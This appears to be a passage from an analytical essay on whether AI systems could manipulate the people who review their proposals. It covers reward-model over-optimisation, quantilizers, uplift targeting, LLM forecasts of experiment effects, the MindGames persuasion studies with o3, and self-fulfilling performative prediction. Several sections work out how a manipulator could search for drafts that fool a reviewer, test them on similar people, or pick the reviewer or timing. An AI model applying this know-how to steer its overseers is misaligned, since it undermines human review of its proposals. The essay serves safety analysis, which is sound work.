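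Light tails don't guarantee that influence keeps growing, because errors may depend on the true effect. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the predictor is exactly right about drafts with a strong effect in either direction but makes large errors that average zero on drafts with a middling effect. A hard enough search then picks middling drafts that the predictor greatly overrates, and the true effect of the winner falls to zero. They suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality somehow, which would explain why experiments find that hard searches do harm even though the scores look light-tailed.

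### Rise and fall in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted curves to this harm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward from best-of-n sampling follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning the last term is β log d instead of βd. The coefficient α describes how quickly the search pays off at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Having fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 candidates, the researchers used it to predict the results of searches of up to 60,000, and the predictions held.

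The normal example has no such peak, so something else must cause the decline. The paper attributes it mainly to inputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. By the formula, halving β while α stays the same doubles the highest true reward and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. If the old reward model gave its best result with 100 candidates, the new one would give its best result with about five million. So a better predictor gives more influence per candidate and makes much larger searches worthwhile.

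These experiments date from 2022 and used small models by current standards, but later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs when a language model is trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model to predict them, and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to the results.

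*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measured how the peak in true reward depends on the amount of feedback. The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, made by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people, and then searched up to 8,192 candidates. The peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M by a factor of 500, from 600 to 300,000, increases √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4.

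In their simplified model, comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared, so a search can do no better than the best response in the data. Progress is slow because the best of many normal draws improves very little as the number of draws grows. This is discouraging for a manipulator who has to pay for each comparison. But the trend persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, so inconsistent judges may offer less protection than one would expect. The researchers have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

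### Avoiding the predictor's mistakes

Developers have tried to make searches safer by combining several reward models, in the hope that a bad response won't score well with all of them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it, and describes several real exploits that still worked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on the combined judgments of several evaluating models. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose at first and later fell, while the combined reward kept rising. The model seemed to have found strategies that worked on all the evaluators, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

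Another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The second network does this badly for answers unlike those it has seen, so its error is a rough measure of how unusual an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and pick the answer with the highest resulting score.

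On school maths, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n sampling peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512. On a set of harder and very different reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% without the penalty, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with it. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1% at 512 candidates, so the reward model reduced accuracy on those tasks and the penalty only partly made up for it.

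Yu and colleagues want better answers, but a manipulator could use the same penalty to avoid trying drafts that score well with the predictor and fail on the reviewer. The penalty would rule out some strange drafts that would have worked on the reviewer, but the rest would work more reliably. Remedies for over-optimisation can therefore weaken the protection people get from a predictor's errors.

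### Learning from people's actual responses

The protection weakens much faster if the searcher can see how people actually respond. In the normal example, suppose someone tries the ten highest-scoring drafts out of 10,000 on people similar to the reviewer and keeps the one that works best. If these trials measure the effects exactly, the true effect rises from 2.7 to about 3.5, compared with 3.9 for a perfect predictor. With rare misfires the improvement is far larger, from almost nothing to more than 3, because the trials expose the misfires and the ten drafts usually include several good ones. Real verdicts are noisy, so a manipulator would need more than ten trials, but would not need a better theory of how the reviewer thinks.

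Retraining the predictor on people's responses to these drafts corrects its mistakes about people, so future searches benefit too. If a draft fools only the predictor, people reject it, and the new training data lower the score of similar drafts. But if a draft fools people, they approve it, and retraining leaves its score high.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates that the true reward rises by β × d × log k if developers divide reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so new rounds reduce the damage from unfamiliar inputs but not the ordinary shortfall from noise.

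The protection therefore lasts longer when feedback is scarce. A reviewer who judges a few safety rules a month gives little feedback, and may become suspicious after several odd drafts. A chatbot with millions of users can collect more reactions in a day than the reviewer will give in a lifetime, and Hackenburg and colleagues needed only about 56,000 conversations to train a useful predictor of persuasion. Responses to deliberate attempts to influence people also provide the data needed for interventional prediction. Feedback is scarcest for decisions that people make only once, though feedback on similar, smaller decisions might be a fair substitute.

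### Searching less hard

A search that fails to steer people as intended may still do harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026) study a very capable AI that maximises a fixed measure of outcomes which only approximates what its designers want. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result tends to be catastrophic unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. The theorem isn't specific to persuasion, but it gives developers a reason to limit a search even when they expect the predictor to have errors.

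MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, an AI design proposed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at that AI safety institute. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks these actions by how well they are expected to serve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each one is. With q = 1 it imitates the ordinary distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more like a planner that always takes the best available action.

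The appeal is a bound on hidden costs. If D(x) is the ordinary probability of an action x, the quantilizer chooses x with probability at most D(x)/q. For any harm c(x) that is never negative,

expected harm ≤ sum of c(x) × D(x)/q = (expected harm under D)/q.

Choosing from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, which is very likely safe even if nobody has checked the apples.

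In the pool of 1,000 drafts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 5% chooses among 50 drafts, of which only the highest-scoring one is unsound. It submits a sound draft 98% of the time, and the reviewer approves its choice about 80% of the time. Best-of-20 sampling also makes any draft at most 20 times as likely to be chosen, but it submits a sound draft only 63% of the time, because about a third of searches draw no sound draft. This fits Taylor's result that quantilizing is the best strategy for a given limit on harm. Stricter selection is not always better, though, because choosing from the top 0.1% of this pool always selects the highest-scoring draft, which is unsound.

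Limiting optimisation also reduces performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that it restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad, and is unlikely to be worthwhile. In the normal example, a random choice from the top 10% has an average true effect of 1.2, and one from the top 1% has 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000. If the score measures how well an AI solves a research problem, the AI's developers would lose a similar share of the benefit, and a competitor might not accept that loss.

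*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the measured reward differed from the intended one. In one task, an AI that was meant to hop was rewarded for leaning forward, and it learned to lean until it fell over. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than AIs that maximised the measured reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if actions can be far better than their scores suggest as well as far worse, because much of the value of ordinary behaviour may come from rare, very good actions that the quantilizer skips.

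Conversations are a harder case than single drafts. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An AI that picks each of ten successive messages from its top 10% could make a particular sequence of messages up to ten billion times as likely as it would be without that selection, so the bound becomes too loose to be of much use. Quantilizing the whole conversation as one action would restore the bound, but the AI would have to plan its side of the conversation in advance, including how to respond to each thing the person might say.

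The bound is also only as good as the ordinary distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Human writing is an obvious choice, but people often flatter and mislead one another. If 5% of ordinary drafts flatter the reviewer and flattery reliably wins approval, a quantilizer that picks from the top 5% could flatter every time without breaking its guarantee. It therefore protects the reviewer much better against strange manipulation that only a hard search would find than against familiar kinds. A quantilizer also limits only the system that uses it, so someone else with a copy of the predictor could still search as hard as they liked.

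## Do skill at predicting people and skill at influencing them come apart?

A predictor that makes no errors can still be useless for influencing people if it predicts only what they will do when nobody tries to influence them. Suppose a phone company has time to call one of two customers who might cancel. Customer A will leave with 90% probability whether or not the company calls. Customer B will leave with 40% probability without a call and 10% with one. If the company calls the customer who is most likely to leave, it will call A, and the call won't change A's chance of leaving. Calling B instead would lower B's chance of leaving by 30 percentage points.

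Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of an outcome y in cases where x happens to be true, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability if someone makes x true. The effect of a call is

P(leave | do(call)) − P(leave | do(no call)),

which is zero for A and −30 points for B.

Observed patterns can even suggest the opposite of an action's real effect. Suppose the company has so far called only customers who complained. Of these, 60% left (P(leave | call) = 60%), though 70% would have left without the call. Among customers who never complained, and so weren't called, 10% left (P(leave | no call) = 10%). Calls therefore seem to drive customers away, although each call lowered the risk of leaving by 10 points. A model trained on these records, like the predictor that linked long reports with rejection, can forecast well as long as the company doesn't change how it chooses whom to call, but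 still be a bad guide to whom it should call.

### Choosing whom to influence

Many companies do the equivalent of calling customer A when they train a model to find the customers most likely to leave and send them an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice with two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices, and a phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza then used machine learning to estimate how much the offer changed the chance of leaving for each kind of customer.

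Aiming the offers at the most responsive customers, instead of those most likely to leave, cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some cases, offers to the customers at highest risk made more of them leave. *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* (Grewal, 2019) explains that the comparison comes from simulations on data from both experiments, so neither company ran the two policies side by side.

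Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a similar gap among more than 53,000 students in New York. The City University of New York sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues estimate that if the university could have reminded only some students, it would have done best to pick those with a middling chance of applying without a reminder. Picking the students most likely to apply would also have worked well, but picking those least likely to apply, who seem the obvious choice, would have worked very badly.

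A simple model explains the pattern. Athey and colleagues assume that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of applying, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the student's chance of applying without a reminder. The reminder then makes the most difference to undecided students, whose chance of applying is near 50%. If it raises a student's chance from 37% to 43.4%, it raises a 50% chance to 56.6%, but a 5% chance only to 6.4% and a 95% chance only to 96.1%.

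This model combines a forecast of how students would behave without a reminder with one number from the trial. It still chose whom to remind better than a method that estimated each student's response directly, because individual responses are noisy and hard to learn. Reminding half of the students, chosen by the preferred rule, would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) makes the general point that forecasts of outcomes can be good guides to whom to target when outcomes and effects are correlated.

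An ordinary forecast therefore doesn't show whom to influence, and the most obvious guess can be the worst. But finding out may not require a completely different kind of model. In the student case, one randomised trial was enough to make the forecast useful for this purpose.

### Forecasting how people respond in experiments

Language models can now learn from many experiments at once. Researchers decide what each participant in an experiment faces, so a model that learns from experiments learns something about how people respond when someone changes their situation.

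The best-known example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). Centaur predicts the choices of people it was not trained on better than existing cognitive models do. It also predicts choices well when researchers change a task's cover story or structure, and in some entirely new kinds of task.

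Critics mostly object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is becoming a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a two-stage task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mixture of planners and repeaters without an explicit mechanism for planning in the task. Its average score for predicting individual choices there is the same as if it had always given 60% probability to the option the person chose, compared with 50% for guessing between two options.

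Someone who only wants to steer people can ignore part of this criticism, because they can use a method without knowing why it works. But the lack of a mechanism matters to them if it makes the predictions fail in situations they create. A high score on ordinary choices can't rule out such failures, as the example of the model that mostly repeats its last choice shows.

A more direct test is to have a model forecast how much an intervention will change people's answers. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate how different Americans would answer under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the forecast. These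 forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects, including effects from studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was lower for a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled experts.

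GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know whether an effect is large enough to matter. It matters much less for a planner that picks the best of several messages, because doubling every score doesn't change their ranking.

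The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could tell which social media posts would most reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. Even then, its forecasts give the user a capacity to influence people.

Newer models forecast much better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked the models to predict the size of each effect. Vivalt used only results that became public after a model's training data ended. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that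 used the average effect from the other papers.

Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies themselves. Where Vivalt could subtract this, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, 62% lower than the 0.0383 from always predicting no effect. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For all but the oldest of the six, about 75% to 83% of results fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%. There was little sign of GPT-4's twofold exaggeration, although the two projects covered different kinds of experiment. Vivalt cautions that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

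Models can often predict the direction of an effect in groups too, which matters if a reviewer discusses a proposal with colleagues. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate discussions of foreign-policy problems. In one, they described the options for responding to an epidemic in terms of either lives lost or lives saved. In another, they attributed a proposal to either a friendly or a hostile source. Some simulated groups were made up of equals, and others had a leader with advisers. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human effect in five of six comparisons.

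### When realistic answers give wrong effects

A model can also sound very much like people and still wrongly predict what would change them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) compared the two abilities on the same simulated answers. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change, or none. Three small language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and actions.

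The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to real responses. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models were off by 24 to 26 points and the regressions by 23 to 24. But the models were off by about 9 points when predicting the average effects of the messages, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the models' accuracy on answers was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on effects (0.10).

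Making a model's answers more realistic could make its predictions of a message's effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose prompts using only data from people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included examples from similar respondents, and it increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's predictions of actions, the error rose from 8 points to 44.

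The models may have made errors about actions because they inferred what people would do from what they would say. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 or more in the simulated answers. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern.

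Li and Ji used cheap models that were already dated, and Vivalt's results suggest that better ones make smaller errors. Vivalt also asked for the effect directly, while Li and Ji simulated individuals and subtracted one group's average from another's. Li and Ji's warning still applies to any predictor tested only on how well it matches people's answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, its predicted spread of answers matched the human one 26% better than before the training. Its predictions of what influences people need not have improved by the same margin.

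A system can be good at predicting people without being good at influencing them. This is fairly common among systems that have learned only from people observed without intervention, or that have been judged only on realism. The two skills look much less separate in the strongest general-purpose models, because these models forecast the effects of interventions nobody has tried, and a planner needs little more than such forecasts to rank its options.

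### Persuading people without working out what they think

The opposite case is an AI that influences people well but reasons poorly about their minds. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames, which tests whether a persuader can find out what someone believes and wants and then use that information to persuade them. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for understanding behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

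Each of three proposals, for instance about AI policy, affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target knows only five of them and at first prefers proposal C, but would choose B if it learned the other four. The persuader may not lie and wants the target to choose A, which will happen only if the persuader reveals two particular facts and withholds two others.

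The target is a simple program. It answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing, and always picks the proposal that best fits its assigned values given what it knows. In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see the target's values and knowledge. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader has to ask. Someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

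(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both facts that would spoil the plan, and the second is the chance of then including both facts that are needed. Their product is highest with six facts, at 7.5%.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues had o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, play the game. People replaced the program as the target in the second and third experiments. In the second, they were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the third, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The percentages show how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

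| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuaders, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the program's beliefs and values, it did no better than chance. When it tried to persuade people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition.

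Moore and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways of understanding minds. A persuader with *associative* understanding links cues to behaviour, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A persuader with *causal* understanding treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, and so can work out which belief to change to get a different action. Moore and colleagues think that people have both kinds and that o3 may have only associative understanding.

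The way o3 played fits this reading. Against the program in the hidden condition, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. When the targets were people, o3 still revealed four or five facts per game but asked hardly any questions. In the hidden condition with assigned values, it persuaded 51% of people, while the facts that came up in those conversations would have persuaded the program 2% of the time.

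People were easier to persuade than the program for several reasons, not all of them worrying. They often said what they wanted without being asked. If two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, but a person might switch as a favour to the persuader. In 19% of the games with assigned values, people made choices that served those values better than the program's would have. Some of this influence was therefore closer to cooperation than to manipulation. But persuaders also seem to have changed what people cared about. In one conversation, for example, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

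### How much the MindGames results show

The experiments with people were small. The researchers had to drop more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values it was supposed to have. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games.

The failure of o3 in the hidden condition is also doubtful evidence that it lacks causal understanding. In the revealed condition it persuaded the program 65% of the time, nearly three times as often as people did, so it could work out which facts would change a choice once it was given the target's beliefs and values. In the hidden condition it failed to collect that information. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this failure could come from weak planning over several steps, limited working memory, or a poor fit with a target that reveals nothing unless asked, rather than from a lack of causal understanding.

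Their first paper, which tested an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, gives another reason for doubt. That model was also near chance in the hidden condition, and a suggestion that it ask about the target's preferences hardly helped. But when the game made it choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it succeeded in 80% of games, about as often as in the revealed condition. After seeing an example of a successful game, it succeeded in 60%. These figures come from 20 games each. They suggest that o1-preview had much of the required capacity but was not disposed to use it, and that a small change to the instructions could change that.

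o3 is the only model that Moore and colleagues tested on people, and it is now old. Its 6% result is weak evidence about current systems, which plan over far longer tasks. The finding more likely to last is that people can be persuaded by someone who has asked them almost nothing.

This seems to hold for human persuaders as well. In the hidden condition, they asked the program about six questions per game but asked people only between one and two. What they told people with assigned values persuaded 34% of them, but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Moore and colleagues connect this with the theory that people reason explicitly about others' minds only when they have to, because it takes effort. Some people won the hidden game every time and others never did, but nobody has yet checked whether the winners are better at changing people's real opinions.

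### Does it help to know the individual?

Several groups, including Salvi and colleagues, have found that language models can persuade people better than other people can. But in an open debate, a model might win by adapting to its opponent or by having good general arguments, and Moore and colleagues point out that such studies usually don't show which. Comparing the two conditions of MindGames gives a better indication, because the persuader has the same facts in both and only its information about the target differs.

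Seeing the target's values and knowledge made no significant difference for human persuaders in any of the three experiments. It raised o3's success rate against the program from 6% to 65%. Against people with assigned values, o3's rate rose from 51% to 66%, which could be due to chance. Against people with their own values, it rose from 43% to 94%, which was significant in the planned analysis but not when the researchers included more of the games. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments also suggest that the benefit is small in ordinary conversation, since personalisation added less than half a point on average.

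The experiments on customers and students found larger gains, but they used knowledge of individuals to choose whom to influence. The university sent every student in a group the same kind of reminder, and the gain came from choosing who should get one. So far, there is better evidence that knowing individuals helps in deciding whom to influence than in deciding what to say to them. An AI with a single reviewer can't choose whom to persuade, though it may be able to choose when to submit a proposal. If there are several reviewers, it may also be able to choose which of them sees the proposal.

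How carefully the listener thinks probably matters too. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a well-known theory in psychology, people sometimes weigh the content of a message and sometimes rely on surface cues, such as how much the speaker says. Moore and colleagues suggest that a persuader who understands the listener's beliefs has the greatest advantage with people who weigh the content. They have not tested this, but the program in their first experiment is an extreme case of such a listener. It responded only to relevant facts, and o3 could persuade it only after seeing its values and knowledge.

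People and language models can therefore influence someone without predicting that individual in detail, and this may be how they usually persuade. RaCaS, the reward program built on a hunch, is another example. Influence without any prediction is much harder to find. The hunch behind RaCaS was itself a general expectation about people, and o3's habit of supplying many facts works because most listeners respond to them.

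Keeping information about the reviewer away from the AI would therefore protect the reviewer least against generic persuasion, which needs no such information, and most against arguments fitted to a careful reader's particular beliefs. The AI in the opening case has learned from thousands of earlier reviews, so it starts out much closer to the revealed condition than to the hidden one.

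## Can a system trained only to predict end up steering what it predicts?

A forecast can change people's behaviour even if the forecaster only wants to be right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also affect which roads drivers take, and crime forecasts affect where police patrol, which may deter some of the crimes.

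*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. This is too broad, because a forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing. But people usually want forecasts because they intend to act on them.

Dezfouli and colleagues had to train a separate adversary to manipulate people with their predictor. A separate adversary may be unnecessary when predictions are performative, meaning that they influence what they predict. If developers score a system on how well its published forecasts match what happens, it can improve its score by learning more about people or by making them easier to predict.

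### When two forecasts would both come true

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of how likely a bank is to fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecast is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would both be correct. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy roughly as a prediction that makes itself true. They remark that a true prediction is hard to fault, though people rightly distrust this kind.

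Developers often score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If a forecast p is correct, its average log loss is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The expected log loss is 0.325 for the forecast of 10% and 0.056 for the forecast of 99%. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore does better by announcing the collapse, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than the fate of a bank that will probably survive.

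Accuracy favours whichever outcome is most predictable, whether that is good or bad for the depositors. If a calm forecast lowered the chance of failure to 0.5%, its log loss would be 0.031, and accuracy would favour keeping depositors calm.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on the predictions of a model with settings θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it helped to produce:

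PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data that this model produces:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable).

In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that neither property implies the other in general, so an optimal forecast can be wrong.

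Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of heads by two points.

| Forecast | Chance of heads forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned before forecasts had any effect | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
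| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is off by almost seven points but still has the lowest average error, because it makes heads more likely and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

Developers often retrain a model on the latest outcomes when the data changes. In this example, retraining would move the forecast from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually to the stable 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

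Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal and develop algorithms that minimise performative risk directly. This makes sense for a decision maker who suffers the losses, but it means the algorithm searches for predictions that make people's behaviour easier to predict.

### How much can a platform gain by steering?

Internet platforms sell predictions about their users and can also influence them. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) writes prediction error as y − ŷ, where y is what the user does and ŷ is what the platform predicted. Data scientists normally reduce the error by improving ŷ. A platform can also reduce it by pushing y towards ŷ, for example by sending notifications or changing what appears in a feed.

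The most worrying example is an app that helps people manage stress and buys predictions of their mental health risk from a platform. The app's maker wants to help high-risk users, but the platform could make its predictions more accurate by increasing the stress of users it had already rated as high-risk. The platform's record of accuracy would look excellent, though its predictions might be much less accurate when the app's maker used them without the platform's intervention.

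A platform could make its predictions come true without anyone there planning it. Shmueli and Tafti warn that this could result from reinforcement learning that combines prediction with influence over users. They don't present evidence that platforms do this, but they argue that platforms have both the techniques and a financial incentive.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm can move people. Let z(u) describe what person u does now, and z_f(u) what they would do if the firm took action f, such as deploying a new predictor. For n people, the firm's performative power is

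P = sup over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how much a person's behaviour changes. It is the average change under whichever available action changes people most. In the traffic example, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains, it is how much a platform can influence traffic by changing its published forecasts.

The same measure can describe the newspaper's power over the bank. Suppose the newspaper now forecasts a 10% chance of failure. A forecast of 99% would raise the actual chance by 89 percentage points, so if a changed outcome counts as a distance of 1, the newspaper's performative power is at least 0.89. A newspaper that nobody reads has a performative power of zero.

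Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits what a predictor can gain by steering. Let θ_learn be the best model for data from some past deployment, and θ_best the performatively optimal model. Then

PR(θ_learn) ≤ PR(θ_best) + 4LP,

where L is how fast the loss can change as people's behaviour changes. If P is close to zero, a firm can do almost as well by learning from existing data as by steering people. If P is large, steering may pay, but the formula gives only an upper limit on the gain.

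In Hardt and colleagues' model of people who adapt to a firm's decisions, a monopoly that can treat each user differently has the most power. Competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce each firm's power to zero, but real services are rarely perfect substitutes. The researchers also show how to estimate a lower limit on a real platform's power from experiments that swap the top two items on a screen and record what people then choose.

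Performative power is a capacity, so a firm may have a great deal of it and never use it. The score can be equally high for a useful traffic warning and a false alarm.

### Does training reward self-fulfilling forecasts?

A predictor trained on a fixed set of past cases gains nothing during training by influencing people, because its forecasts cannot change outcomes that are already recorded. It may still influence people after release, but training has not selected it for doing so.

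Many systems keep learning after release, and *Predictors as Agents* argues that these could end up behaving like planners. The essay imagines a predictor trained on video from a camera in an AI lab, where staff consult its forecasts. Bob suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him. If the system forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. According to the essay, the system would learn to give whichever forecast was easier to get right. A very powerful system might even find a speech that made everyone who heard it behave extremely predictably.

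The essay's author later concluded that this argument was wrong. Suppose the model assigns a 70% chance to self-fulfilling outcome A and a 30% chance to B. People's reactions then produce A about 70% of the time, so training pulls the model towards the proportions it already has. Learning to predict the details of B very well doesn't make the model forecast B more often. The author still expects the model to drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts that are simple for it to learn, which could have odd results.

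In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts the model after each outcome to assign that outcome a higher probability. The adjustment treats the outcome as a constant, ignoring how a different forecast would have changed it. Treutlein and Hudson study this kind of training in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. It leads to forecasts that come true once people have reacted to them, but it does not select the ones that are easiest to get right.

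In the bank example, a model that starts at 10% and learns only from outcomes after its own forecasts would therefore stay near 10%, because its training data never includes the lower loss it could get by starting a panic. But suppose a company tests ten models by publishing each one's forecasts about different banks, then keeps the model with the lowest loss. It would keep a model that predicts collapses. The company uses the same measure of accuracy, but it now compares the results of different forecasts.

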